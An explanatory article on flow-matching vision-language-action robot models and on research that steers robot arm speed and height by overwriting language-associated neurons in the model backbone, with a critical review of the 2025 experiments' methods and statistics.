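# Steering flow-matching vision-language-action models through neurons in their language backbone

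## What is a flow-matching vision-language-action model?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images, a written instruction and often the positions of a robot's joints, and outputs actions for the robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. This pretrained model is the VLA's backbone. A flow-matching VLA adds a smaller network, the action expert, which starts from random numbers and, over several steps, turns them into a sequence of motor commands.

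π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, set the pattern for these models. Black, Brown and colleagues (*π0*, 2024) trained it on about 10,000 hours of their own demonstrations, covering 7 robot configurations and 68 tasks, and on an open dataset from 22 robots. Its successor, π0.5, has the same two-part design, as do SmolVLA and X-VLA, two smaller models that Han, Han and Yi (*AdaVLA*, 2026) place in the same group.

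Because the backbone began as a language model, some of its neurons may still be associated with words such as "slow" or "high". Researchers have tried to change how a robot moves by changing the activity of those neurons. Whether this can work in a flow-matching model depends on how the two networks connect.

### One inference, from images to motion

π0 receives two or three camera images, a command and the robot's joint angles. An image encoder cuts each image into patches and turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The words of the command become vectors of the same length. Each vector occupies one slot in a sequence, and these slots are the tokens. The backbone processes the image and instruction tokens together. The joint angles bypass it in π0 and go straight to the action expert.

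The model outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions (50 in Black and colleagues' work). The robot carries out the first part of the chunk without calling the model again, then takes new images and requests another chunk. Arms that run at 20 actions a second execute 16 actions from each chunk, so they call the model every 0.8 seconds. Faster robots, which run at 50 actions a second, execute 25 and call it every half second. Black and colleagues also tried averaging the overlapping parts of successive chunks, but dropped this because it made performance worse.

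This process runs in a loop, so if the hand drifts two centimetres too high in one chunk, the next images show the error and the model responds to it. Any change to the model's internals therefore affects the motion both directly and through later camera images.

### What a transformer layer does

The backbone and the action expert are both transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure. Each token has a vector, called its residual stream, that passes through the stack. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector, first in an attention step and then in a feed-forward step.

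Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens that token may attend to, and gives a larger weight to those whose keys match better. The keys therefore determine where a token gets its information from. The layer then takes the weighted average of those tokens' values, which contain the information, and adds a projection of that average to the residual stream.

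The feed-forward step treats each token separately. It consists of thousands of hidden units, the neurons. Neuron *i* computes an activation a_i from the current vector x, and each neuron also has a fixed vector of output weights v_i, its value vector. The step adds the sum of all these contributions:

x ← x + a_1(x)·v_1 + a_2(x)·v_2 + … + a_m(x)·v_m

Training sets the value vectors once. Only the activations vary with the images and the instruction, so a neuron always pushes the residual stream along the same line, by a varying amount. (The terminology is unfortunate. A neuron's value vector is a fixed set of weights and has nothing to do with the values in attention, which the layer computes afresh for every input.)

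### Two ways to get actions out of a backbone

A language model ends in a vocabulary head, which converts the last residual vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The simplest way to make such a model control a robot is to have some entries, called action tokens, represent pieces of motion. The model picks one action token at a time, appending each to the sequence before picking the next, and a decoder converts the finished string of action tokens into robot commands. This is autoregressive generation, which chatbots also use to write text. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) gives OpenVLA and π0-FAST as examples. OpenVLA's backbone is from the Llama 2 family, and π0-FAST's is PaliGemma, Google's small open vision-language model.

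π0-FAST has no action expert, although its name suggests a faster π0 with the same parts. In *pi0 codebase thoughts*, the programmer vyeevani (2025) describes expecting one but finding a single PaliGemma in the released code. Physical Intelligence estimates that inference takes about four to five times as long with π0-FAST as with π0. The distinction between the two models matters here because the 2025 robot experiments on steering through backbone neurons used π0-FAST.

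π0 and π0.5 follow the other design. The backbone processes the images and the instruction once and writes no action tokens. The action expert has its own tokens, one for each action in the chunk, and its own weights. The two networks meet only in attention, where the expert's queries run against the backbone's keys as well as its own, layer by layer. An attention mask, a rule about which tokens may attend to which, makes the traffic one-way: action tokens can attend to image and instruction tokens, and never the reverse.

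Because of that rule, the backbone's keys and values do not depend on the actions. The model computes them once per chunk, stores them in a key-value cache, and reuses them each time the expert runs, which saves considerable time. On a consumer graphics card, Black and colleagues measured 32 milliseconds for the single pass over the observation and 27 milliseconds for all ten passes of the action expert. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for use aboard robots, Han and colleagues found that π0.5 spent more time on the ten expert passes, about 558 milliseconds, than on the backbone and image processing, which took about 387.

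π0.5 also differs from π0 in its training. Physical Intelligence used a method called knowledge insulation, which keeps the action expert's training signal from altering the backbone. Its public code, openpi, runs π0.5 with the flow-matching output only.

### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity that carries random noise to a sample of the data. The data here are action chunks. Take a chunk from a human demonstration, draw random noise of the same shape, and mix the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

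x_τ = (1 − τ)·noise + τ·action

At τ = 0 this is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated chunk. In between, x_τ moves along a straight line, and its velocity with respect to τ is action − noise, the same at every point. The expert sees the mixture, the value of τ and, through the cache, the observation o. Its training loss is the average squared error of its predicted velocity v:

L = E ‖ v(x_τ, τ, o) − (action − noise) ‖²

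To produce a new chunk, the model draws fresh noise and lets the expert's velocities carry it along. It does so in small jumps of size δ, a procedure known as the Euler update:

x_{τ+δ} = x_τ + δ·v(x_τ, τ, o)

Each jump is one denoising step. The π0 paper uses ten steps, with δ = 0.1, and *MambaAct* (Pham, Nguyen Le and colleagues, 2026) describes this setting as a common choice for flow-matching VLAs.

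For example, if the demonstrated action is the single number 0.4 and the noise is −1.0, the velocity is 1.4. Ten steps of 0.14 then move the value from −1.0 to 0.4. With a perfect velocity, one step of 1.4 would give the same result.

During generation there is no demonstrated action to aim at, so the expert predicts the average of all the velocities that fit its inputs, as it learned to do in training. Suppose half the demonstrators went round a cup on the left and half on the right. At τ = 0 the noise holds no information about either route, so the best prediction points towards the average of the two, straight at the cup. After a few steps the partly formed chunk leans to one side, and the predictions start to favour that side. The path from noise to actions therefore bends, and following it takes several steps.

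How much the path bends in practice is less clear. Han and colleagues conjecture that it stays nearly straight unless the model is uncertain, and they built a method that skips the remaining steps when two successive velocities match. Combined with some pruning of the backbone, the method cut π0.5's latency on the Jetson from 959 to 513 milliseconds without lowering its success rate in simulation. This result fits the conjecture, though part of the speedup came from the pruning.

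Black and colleagues also gave the noisy end of the path extra weight in training. They argue that an observation narrows down the right action far more than a caption narrows down the right picture, which makes even the average action hard to predict from an observation. The expert has to make this prediction when τ is close to 0.

The π0 paper and the openpi code run time in opposite directions, with t = 1 − τ. The paper puts noise at τ = 0, as flow-matching work usually does, while the code puts it at t = 1, as in diffusion, the older family of denoising methods. *Noise schedules considered harmful* (2024) explains the two conventions. In the code, the target is therefore noise − action, and the sampler takes steps of −0.1 from t = 1 down to 0. The two versions are equivalent, but the π0 paper prints the code's target, noise − action, with its own path and update. That combination would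 push the chunk away from the data and looks like a slip in notation. Han and colleagues use the same time direction as the π0 paper and give the target as action − noise. Here τ = 0 always means noise, and "early" denoising steps are the noisy ones.

### How large the two networks are

The π0 paper and openpi agree on nearly all the dimensions of the model:

| | Backbone (PaliGemma) | Action expert |
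|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 3 billion | about 300 million |
| Layers | 18 | 18 |
| Width of the residual stream | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Neurons per layer | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Query heads per layer | 8 | 8 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 1 | 1 |
| Numbers per head | 256 | 256 |

A head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel. The paper lists 18 query heads and the code 8. The code's figure is probably right, because 8 heads of 256 numbers each make up the width of 2,048. The neuron counts also differ. *Gemma explained*, Google's overview of the language model inside PaliGemma, lists the feed-forward size as 32,768, twice the number in the table. Each neuron in this design has two sets of input weights, one of which acts as a gate on the other, and the larger figure probably counts both sets.

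The backbone thus has 294,912 neurons and the expert 73,728. The two networks can have different widths because they share no residual stream, but their number of layers and head shape must match so that the expert's queries fit the backbone's keys. Because there is only one key-value head, the backbone gives the expert just 256 key values and 256 value-vector entries per token at each layer, compared with 2,048 numbers in the residual stream. The expert in π0.5 is about the same size as π0's, with 311.5 million parameters by Pham and colleagues' count.

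### Where researchers test these models

Much of the evidence on steering comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The standard benchmark has four suites of ten tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and one of longer tasks), and the score is usually the percentage of attempts that succeed. Pham and colleagues, for instance, ran 50 attempts at each task. Their model generated ten actions at a time and was called again after the robot had carried out five.

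Han and colleagues measured an average success rate of 98.65 percent for unmodified π0.5 on LIBERO. Because this leaves so little room for improvement, the benchmark is useful for detecting harm from an intervention but nearly useless for showing that one improves success. High scores can also conceal overfitting, so Pham and colleagues added LIBERO-Plus, which contains 10,030 tasks with changes to, for example, the camera, lighting or wording of the instruction.

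DROID is a large dataset of real robot manipulation. The name also refers to the robot platform used to collect it, which is built around a Franka arm. Physical Intelligence has released versions of its models for this platform, including π0-FAST, so that laboratories with the same hardware can run them without training their own.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a network's output by changing its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The method comes from work on language models, where researchers commonly find a direction in the residual stream associated with some property of the text, such as its sentiment, and add a multiple of that direction at a chosen layer. This shifts the output towards the property, and removing the addition restores the original model. One can also set the activations of chosen neurons directly, which controls how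 much of their value vectors is added to the residual stream. People who use these methods on language models try to keep the edit small so that the text stays fluent. Similarly, a steered VLA should still complete the robot's task, but Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that this is harder to preserve than fluency, because each action affects the model's next input and small errors compound.

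## How are neurons for speed and height found in the backbone?

Slowing a robot down by changing the activations of a few of PaliGemma's 294,912 neurons requires first finding the right ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found them with a technique from language-model research that lists the words each neuron promotes most. The technique needs only the model's weights, so nobody has to run the robot or train anything. That was its main attraction for Häon and colleagues, because robot data are expensive and the open datasets are small.

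### From a value vector to a list of words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues developed the technique on two text-only models, GPT-2 and WikiLM, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). It starts from the fact that each feed-forward neuron adds its activation times its value vector, a_i·v_i, to the residual stream x.

The vocabulary head has one vector e_w for every entry w in the vocabulary. The score of w is the dot product e_w·x, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the feed-forward step changes the score of w by

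a_1·(e_w·v_1) + a_2·(e_w·v_2) + … + a_m·(e_w·v_m)

Every neuron therefore contributes separately to the score of every word. The factor e_w·v_i depends only on the weights, and Geva and colleagues call it the static score of w. Sorting the vocabulary by static score for one neuron puts the words that the neuron promotes at the top. Researchers call this projecting a value vector onto the vocabulary.

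The head turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Before the division, the neuron multiplies the exponential for w by exp(a_i·(e_w·v_i)), where a_i is the neuron's activation and e_w·v_i is the static score of w. If "slow" has a static score of 0.3, an activation of 2 multiplies its exponential by about 1.8, and an activation of 10 multiplies it by about 20.

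Geva and colleagues also tried to read the output of a whole feed-forward layer this way, but the results were poor, which is why it makes sense to work neuron by neuron. In GPT-2, 11.8 percent of the top tokens for whole layers fitted some concept, compared with 36.7 percent for single value vectors (leaving aside lists of punctuation and very common words).

The derivation is approximate. The head normally reads only the last layer's vector, but the technique applies it to value vectors from every layer. In PaliGemma, a push from layer 5 passes through 13 more layers, which can respond to it in ways the word list does not capture. The derivation also ignores a normalisation step, although Geva and colleagues checked that their findings hold with it included.

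Another complication is that PaliGemma computes each activation as a product of two numbers, one of which can take either sign, whereas activations in GPT-2 and WikiLM are never far below zero. When a "slow" neuron in PaliGemma has a negative activation, it makes "slow" less likely and promotes the words at the bottom of its list. Häon and colleagues looked only at the top of the list. This matters little for steering, since the experimenter sets the activation to a positive number, but it weakens claims about what the neuron does without intervention.

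### One neuron for "slow"

Häon and colleagues used neuron 234025, among others, to slow a robot arm. The neurons seem to be numbered layer by layer, with 16,384 in each, which would put this one in the fifteenth of 18 layers. Its ten highest-scoring tokens are four spellings of "slow", the word "slowly", a marker for the beginning of a text, and four action tokens, which represent pieces of robot motion. When the neuron's activation is high, it raises the scores of "slow" and the four action tokens at the same time.

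Häon and colleagues did not decode those four action tokens, so we don't know whether the tokens encode slow motion. If they do, that would explain how a word could affect an arm. But most of the other neurons used on the robot have no action tokens in their top ten. If those neurons affect the motion, they probably do so through later layers that respond to "slow" as a word.

### Choosing a concept cluster

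A concept cluster is a set of neurons whose value vectors favour words for the same concept. In Geva and colleagues' study, graduate students in language processing took 8.5 minutes on average to interpret the list of words that one value vector favours. At that rate, one person would need about 42,000 hours to interpret all of PaliGemma's lists, so choosing neurons by reading every list is impractical.

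For the robot, Häon and colleagues searched the top ten tokens of every neuron for keywords and kept the six neurons with the most matches. The keyword was "low" for the low cluster and "high" for the high cluster. For speed they used two keywords each, "slow" and "safe" for the slow cluster and "fast" and "risk" for the fast one. These are some of the 24 neurons they chose, with layers worked out from the neuron numbers:

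| Cluster | Neuron | Layer | Tokens near the top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5674 | 1 | low, lower, lows |
| Low | 230595 | 15 | low, medium, high |
| Low | 263305 | 17 | low and high, in several spellings |
| High | 260217 | 16 | high, followed by low |
| High | 270442 | 17 | high, higher |
| Slow | 73159 | 5 | slow, slowest, calm, calmer |
| Slow | 230490 | 15 | safe, safety |
| Slow | 234025 | 15 | slow, slowly, action tokens |
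| Fast | 259344 | 16 | risk, risky, riesgo |
| Fast | 262123 | 16 | fast, faster, quick |

Three of the six neurons in the slow cluster are "safe" neurons, and two of the six in the fast cluster are "risk" neurons. An experiment with the slow cluster therefore tests slowness and safety together, and cannot show which of them changed the motion. By the same numbering, 21 of the clusters' 24 neurons are in layers 15 to 17, late in the backbone.

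For OpenVLA, Häon and colleagues again picked fast and slow clusters by hand, but found clusters for "up" automatically. OpenVLA's backbone has about 352,000 value vectors. The procedure takes the five highest-scoring tokens of each and averages their output embeddings, which are the head's vectors e_w, with weights that depend on the scores:

s_i = Σ softmax(score of w)·e_w, summed over the top five tokens w

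The softmax gives higher-scoring tokens more weight. With only two tokens, scored 3 and 1, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. The result, s_i, summarises the neuron's word list as a single vector, so neurons with similar lists are close together. A nearest-neighbour algorithm then groups each neuron with the 10, 20 or 40 closest to it, as measured by the angle between their vectors. The procedure embeds the word "up" with the same head and picks the group whose average is closest to that embedding.

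The "up" cluster of ten neurons looks convincing. Several of them have only spellings of "up" in their top five, but others are less clean. One also favours "coming" and "forth", another "left", and a third "Down". Nine of the ten are in the second half of the network, although the search covered all of it. To compare depths, Häon and colleagues also ran the search on each half separately.

They did not compare automatic with manual selection on the same concept. Geva and colleagues made a similar comparison in text, where they made GPT-2 less toxic by setting the activations of ten neurons to 3. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent when they chose the neurons by hand, looking for words such as "safe" and "thank", but only to 52.7 percent when they used an automatic toxicity grader to choose them. The hand search took less than five minutes. An automatic search by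 word similarity might do better than a toxicity grader, but the choice of neurons clearly matters a lot.

### What robot training does to the value vectors

During robot training, OpenVLA and π0-FAST learn to output only action tokens. This could make the word associations from earlier training fade, and the whole approach would then fail. To check, Häon and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of PaliGemma and ten from each layer of the robot-trained model. They call the robot-trained model π0, but its lists contain action tokens, so it is almost certainly π0-FAST.

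Häon and colleagues used Geva and colleagues' rule: a value vector has a pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens have something in common. Some patterns are semantic. The top tokens for one neuron in layer 15 of the robot model include "tough", "strength" and "strong", and those for one in layer 18 include Spanish given names. Other patterns are superficial, such as words that start with the same letters or lists of action tokens. Patterns were about as common before robot training as after it, both overall and among semantic patterns alone.

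The sample is only 180 vectors per model. If about half of them show a pattern, the comparison can miss a real change of up to ten percentage points, and the figures for single layers, with ten vectors each, are weak evidence. Häon and colleagues also report no control with random vectors. Geva and colleagues did run one, and their annotators found about half a concept per random vector, compared with more than one per real value vector, so people evidently see patterns in noise. Semantic patterns are better evidence, because in GPT-2 they accounted for 24.9 percent of the top tokens of real vectors but only 4 percent of those of random vectors. The words therefore probably survived robot training, though the exact rate is uncertain.

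Häon and colleagues also counted how many of the top 100 tokens of each value vector were action tokens. In both OpenVLA and π0-FAST, action tokens made up at least a few percent of these top tokens in every layer and were most common in the last. They conclude that the models refine their choice of action from the earliest layers onwards, without switching sharply from words to motion. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since a static score does not show how often a neuron is active. Häon and colleagues also write that robot training rewired less than 25 percent of the neurons for predicting actions, but they do not define when a neuron counts as rewired.

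They then compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID to see what further training on one robot platform does. They tested whether each token appeared significantly more or less often in the value vectors' top lists after fine-tuning. Nearly all the largest changes were in action tokens. The original model's value vectors were spread fairly evenly over the action tokens, while the fine-tuned model's were concentrated on some of them. Words changed much less. The 200 most common tokens in DROID's instructions appeared 1.2 times as often after fine-tuning, although some became rarer. Their average z-score was 1.0, and a single token would need about 2 to be significant.

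Fine-tuning can still change the activations late in the backbone, where most of the chosen neurons are, even if those neurons keep their word lists. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) fed the same images to OpenVLA and to OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that outputs continuous actions instead of tokens. They compared the average activations in each layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer.

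### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons in the robot clusters are clearly polysemantic, meaning that they respond to or promote several unrelated things. One "safe" neuron also promotes programming terms such as "ArgumentParser" and "memoized", and one "slow" neuron has the French word "soeur" (sister) at the top of its list.

Neurons that promote opposite words are a bigger problem for steering. Neurons 230595 and 263305 are in the low cluster but also promote "high", and neuron 260217 is in the high cluster but also promotes "low". This makes sense in a language model, because both words are likely after "the temperature is", and one neuron can make both more likely while other neurons determine which one is chosen. A robot arm cannot move up and down at once, so such a neuron may not push it in a clear direction. The keyword search does not exclude these neurons, because it counts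 matches without subtracting points for the opposite word.

The share of neurons that get a label depends heavily on the labelling rule. Working on a larger scale, Grant and colleagues matched neurons in the backbone of π0.5 with five classes of robot-related words. In the last layer, they assigned 40.3 percent of neurons to verbs of motion, 18.2 percent to the state of the gripper, 17.7 percent to objects, 13.6 percent to directions and 7.0 percent to spatial relations. The total of about 97 percent is hard to believe for a network that learned mostly from web images and text. This procedure seems to give nearly every neuron a label, whereas Häon and colleagues' rule allows a list to have no pattern.

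Grant and colleagues also labelled OpenVLA-OFT, using 80 finer concepts. In its last layer, 7,245 of 11,008 neurons got the label for "in" and 6,727 got the label for "on", so at least 2,964 neurons have both. This overlap could reflect real polysemanticity or a loose matching rule, but in either case a word label does not show that a neuron is specific to that word.

### Words as a stand-in for behaviour

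Both procedures select neurons by words alone, without testing whether the robot moves differently when the neuron is active. Häon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of a cluster that conflates "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". They also found that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models and tasks, so an "up" neuron in one setting may behave differently in another.

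Many of the words are ambiguous. "High" can describe a shelf, a price or a fever, and a list of spellings doesn't distinguish between these senses. But several lists include words for the same concept in other languages. The "high" neurons also favour Turkish "yüksek" and Dutch "hoog", so they cannot just be detecting spelling.

The word lists also depend on the vocabulary head. OpenVLA and π0-FAST still use this head to produce actions, but many newer VLAs do not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns that tools which rely on properties of text models, such as a single output matrix, can still give plausible numbers on VLAs even though those numbers no longer mean the same thing. An alternative is to start from behaviour, as Buurmeijer and colleagues do when they test whether features relevant to actions can be separated linearly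 in a VLA's internal states.

### Why not sparse autoencoders?

The usual remedy for polysemantic neurons is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on another network's activations. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the standard version. An encoder E turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the few that remain. Training minimises

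‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖E(x)‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total size of the entries in E(x), so the network learns to use as few entries as it can. Each entry has its own direction in the decoder, and ideally each direction stands for one concept, even if the original network spread that concept over many neurons.

Häon and colleagues concede that SAEs separate concepts better, but don't use them because SAEs need a lot of data and the features they learn depend on the dataset. Open robot datasets are limited and probably do not cover all the concepts that a VLA retains from its earlier training on images and text.

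The amount of data has been less of an obstacle than they feared. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs, largely using activations recorded while the models performed simulated tasks, and found 79 distinct manipulation concepts, though this took 4.3 terabytes of recordings and the whole study used about 10,000 hours on data-centre graphics cards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) also trained SAEs on VLA activations, and found features for basic motions, meanings and particular memorised episodes. A word list would be a poor way to find a memorised episode, since no word in the vocabulary stands for it.

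The worry about coverage is better supported. An SAE can only learn concepts that occur in its recordings, and 79 concepts from robot tasks are few compared with a vocabulary that includes given names and stock-photo websites. Swann and colleagues also found that VLAs memorise more when fine-tuned on a small dataset and learn more general features when fine-tuned on larger ones. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned their robot models on 75 and 120 episodes, so SAEs trained on those models might have found mostly memorised episodes.

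SAEs can also hurt the model's performance. When Grant and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, its success rate fell to zero at every layer except the last. They think this happened because even a small error can make the model pick the wrong action token. Setting a few neurons directly doesn't change the other activations in that layer.

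## What did overwriting these neurons do in the 2025 experiments?

Häon and colleagues held chosen clusters of neurons at a constant activation while running OpenVLA in simulation and π0-FAST on a real arm. On the real arm, the "low" and "slow" neurons had the intended effect, but the "high" and "fast" neurons had almost none. The simulated arm moved further with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, but it is less clear which cluster caused the difference.

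### The fixed overwrite

Let S be the concept cluster and α the strength, a number that the experimenter picks. For every input x, the intervention replaces the activation of neuron i with

ã_i(x) = α if i is in S, and a_i(x) otherwise

The feed-forward step then adds up the value vectors as usual. Subtracting the ordinary output from the steered one leaves only the neurons in the cluster:

Δx = Σ (α − a_i(x))·v_i, summed over the neurons i in S

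The residual shift, Δx, is the change in the residual stream just after the edited layer. Later layers compute with the shifted vector, and the vocabulary head turns their output into different scores for the action tokens.

If a "slow" neuron's activation would have been 1, setting it to 10 adds nine copies of its value vector, but if it would have been 12, setting it to 10 removes two copies and makes "slow" weaker. Häon and colleagues do not report the neurons' ordinary activations, so it's hard to know how strong a setting of 10 is. They also write that they "upweight" the neurons by a coefficient, which sounds like multiplication, but in both their formula and their description of the code, the coefficient replaces the activation.

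The overwrite also stops the neuron from responding to its input. In an ordinary run, a "slow" neuron might be active near a fragile object and inactive elsewhere. Overwriting it holds its activation constant for the whole episode. As written, the formula applies at every token position, so an image patch showing the table gets the same activation as the action token that the model is about to write.

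Häon and colleagues also tried a variant on OpenVLA that fixes only the gate, one of the two numbers multiplied to give a neuron's activation. The other number can still vary, and a negative value would reverse the push. In exploratory tests, the variant performed about as well as the full overwrite, though they give no figures. The second number may usually be positive for these neurons, or the tests may have been too coarse to show a difference.

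The overwrite is not specific to robot arms. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) uses it on models that guide an agent along a route described in words. Its rule for selecting neurons is looser, requiring only one concept word among a neuron's top tokens.

### The robot model was π0-FAST

Häon and colleagues appear to have used π0-FAST in their robot experiments, although their abstract says they steered π0 and OpenVLA. The abstract of the published conference version has the same wording, and the caption above the robot results also mentions π0. But in the section on the robot experiments, they write that they used "the 3B-parameter π0-FAST VLA", and in the appendix they describe fine-tuning π0-FAST with the default settings in Physical Intelligence's code. All four robot videos on their project page are labeled "π0-FAST : UR5". The method they describe also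 fits π0-FAST better, because it ends with a changed distribution over action tokens, and π0 does not output action tokens.

In π0-FAST, the network with the overwritten neurons also picks the action tokens, so the shift acts each time it picks one. Neither π0-FAST nor OpenVLA has an action expert, so none of the 2025 experiments tested whether a backbone edit still affects actions after denoising.

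### "Fast" and "slow" in simulation

The OpenVLA experiments used LIBERO-Long, the LIBERO suite of ten longer tasks, and a version of the model already fine-tuned on it. Häon and colleagues fixed the random seeds to compare steered and unsteered runs that started identically. They built "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 and 20 neurons and set them to strengths of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 20. They ran each combination 10 times on each task.

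The experiments measured the displacement of the end effector, the gripper at the end of the arm. The project page describes this as displacement per step, so at a constant number of steps per second, a larger displacement means a faster arm. On average, overwriting the "fast" clusters moved the arm 27.73 percent further than overwriting the "slow" ones. The largest difference for any combination was 148.54 percent.

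The average compares the two interventions, and Häon and colleagues give no matching figure for the unsteered model. Suppose the "fast" clusters did nothing and the "slow" clusters shortened each step by 22 percent. The arm would then move about 28 percent further under the "fast" intervention than under the "slow" one, even though no neuron had made it faster. This is close to what happened later on the real robot. It is also possible that the "fast" clusters caused the whole difference.

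The reported simulation results don't include a random cluster, so we can't tell from them how much overwriting 10 or 20 arbitrary neurons changes the arm's motion. But the difference between "fast" and "slow" suggests that the choice of neurons matters, since both clusters had the same sizes and strengths.

The statistics are harder to interpret. Häon and colleagues report that all 10 matched comparisons were significant at p < 0.001 in a paired t-test, but two cluster sizes and six strengths make 12 comparisons. The project page's total of 78 ablations is consistent with 12, because counting "fast" and "slow" separately gives 24 combinations in the speed test, and the depth test described below adds 54. Either the text omits two comparisons, or each of the 10 comparisons corresponds to one of the 10 tasks.

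They report effect sizes from d = −0.091 to d = 1.419, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. The largest is very large, but the negative value means that the "slow" cluster moved the arm slightly further in at least one comparison. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that "fast" clusters consistently led to larger displacements.

A p-value below 0.001 is also surprising for an effect as small as d = 0.091. If d is based on the spread of the paired differences, reaching p < 0.001 takes about 1,300 pairs, but each combination had only 100 rollouts. Häon and colleagues may have counted every time step as a separate pair. Steps within a rollout resemble each other, so treating them as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If d is instead based on the spread between rollouts, 100 closely matched pairs could be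 enough. Either way, the average difference is probably real, but the p-values add little evidence for it.

### Early and late "up" neurons

A separate test on OpenVLA asked where in the backbone the overwrite works best. Häon and colleagues used their automatic search to find clusters for "up" in the first half of the layers, in the second half and in the whole network. They tried three cluster sizes and the same six strengths, and measured the arm's average displacement along an axis they call Y:

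| Where the search looked | Mean Y-displacement |
|---|---|
| All layers | 0.098 |
| Late layers | 0.086 |
| Early layers | 0.007 |

They give no units. LIBERO positions are normally in metres, which would make the largest figure about 10 centimetres.

Overwriting the early neurons had almost no effect. Häon and colleagues take this as a sign that the backbone represents motion explicitly in its last layers. They may be right, but the early neurons could also have been poorly chosen, since a neuron's word list is least reliable when half the network has yet to process its output.

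The difference between all layers and late layers is negligible (d = −0.062), but Häon and colleagues write on the project page that clusters drawn from all layers "consistently produce stronger motion effects". In the ten-neuron cluster from the whole network, nine neurons come from the second half, so the two searches probably found many of the same neurons, and a consistent difference would be odd.

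The overwrite must have had quite different effects from one run or setting to another. The average for late neurons is twelve times the average for early ones, but the effect size for that contrast is only d = −0.376. Dividing the differences between the averages by their effect sizes gives a spread of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, at least twice the largest average.

### Is Y the vertical axis?

A test of whether "up" neurons move the arm up should measure height. Häon and colleagues never define Y, and in this simulator it is probably horizontal. RLinf's *RL with LIBERO Benchmark*, the documentation for a reinforcement-learning toolkit, explains that LIBERO runs on the robotics software robosuite, which uses the physics engine MuJoCo. It also lists changes in x, y and z position among the robot's actions. In one of robosuite's arm controllers, position commands follow MuJoCo's world axes. Gravity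 in MuJoCo acts along the negative z axis by default, which makes z vertical and y horizontal.

Häon and colleagues might have used "Y" to mean the vertical axis, as on a graph. But if they recorded the simulator's y coordinate, the "up" neurons moved the arm sideways. Overwriting them would still have changed the motion, and the late neurons would still have changed it more than the early ones, but the direction would not match the word "up".

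A sideways effect would not be surprising, because OpenVLA produces seven tokens for each action, one per dimension, all from the same set. The token for 0.428, which is on the list of one of the "up" neurons, can therefore mean a movement in x, y or z, or a rotation, depending on its place in the sequence. The fixed overwrite is the same at all seven places, so it would produce upward motion alone only if later layers responded to "up" just when the model was choosing the vertical component.

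In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered OpenVLA on LIBERO and avoided the ambiguity by reporting height as distance from the ground.

### The tests on a real arm

The robot experiments used a UR5, a six-joint industrial arm, with a gripper and two cameras, one overlooking the workspace and one on the wrist. π0-FAST had not been trained on this set-up and could not perform reasonably with it, so Häon and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations they recorded with a joystick. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

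For the height task, the robot picked up a toy penguin and put it in a basket. In the 75 demonstrations, it carried the penguin low 25 times, at medium height 25 times and high 25 times, always with the instruction "place penguin in basket". For the speed task, the robot put a toy seal on a blue or a white plate, with 20 slow, 20 medium and 20 fast demonstrations for each plate, 120 in all. The instructions named the plate's colour but not the speed. Each task had its own fine-tuned model, which produced actions in chunks of ten. The demonstrations were recorded at ten steps a second, so one chunk corresponds to about a second of motion.

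Leaving out the labels was sensible because it meant that fine-tuning did not teach the models to associate the word "low" with a low path. If the "low" neurons lower the arm, that association must come from elsewhere, most likely from earlier training on language or on other robots.

But the variation also made steering easier. The fine-tuned model had seen three heights, and the instruction didn't specify which to use, so steering could shift it towards one of them. Once the hand was on a low path, the next images would look like those from a low demonstration and keep it there. Häon and colleagues describe the result as zero-shot control, which is accurate in the sense that nobody trained the steering itself. The experiment does not show that the neurons can produce a kind of motion absent from the demonstrations.

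Each intervention set six neurons to a strength of 10. Häon and colleagues compared it with the unsteered model, with setting six random neurons to the same strength, and with adding words to the instruction, such as "low place penguin in basket" or "slow safe place seal on blue plate". They ran each condition of the height task ten times and recorded the highest point the end effector reached.

The speed task worked differently. At each point in the run, the model computed actions under every condition from the same images, but the robot carried out only the unsteered actions. Häon and colleagues then measured the average distance between successive predicted positions, over ten runs. These are the results they describe:

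| Condition | Maximum height (penguin) | Predicted speed (seal) |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" or "slow" neurons | lowest of all conditions | slowest of all conditions |
| "High" or "fast" neurons | similar to no intervention | similar to no intervention |
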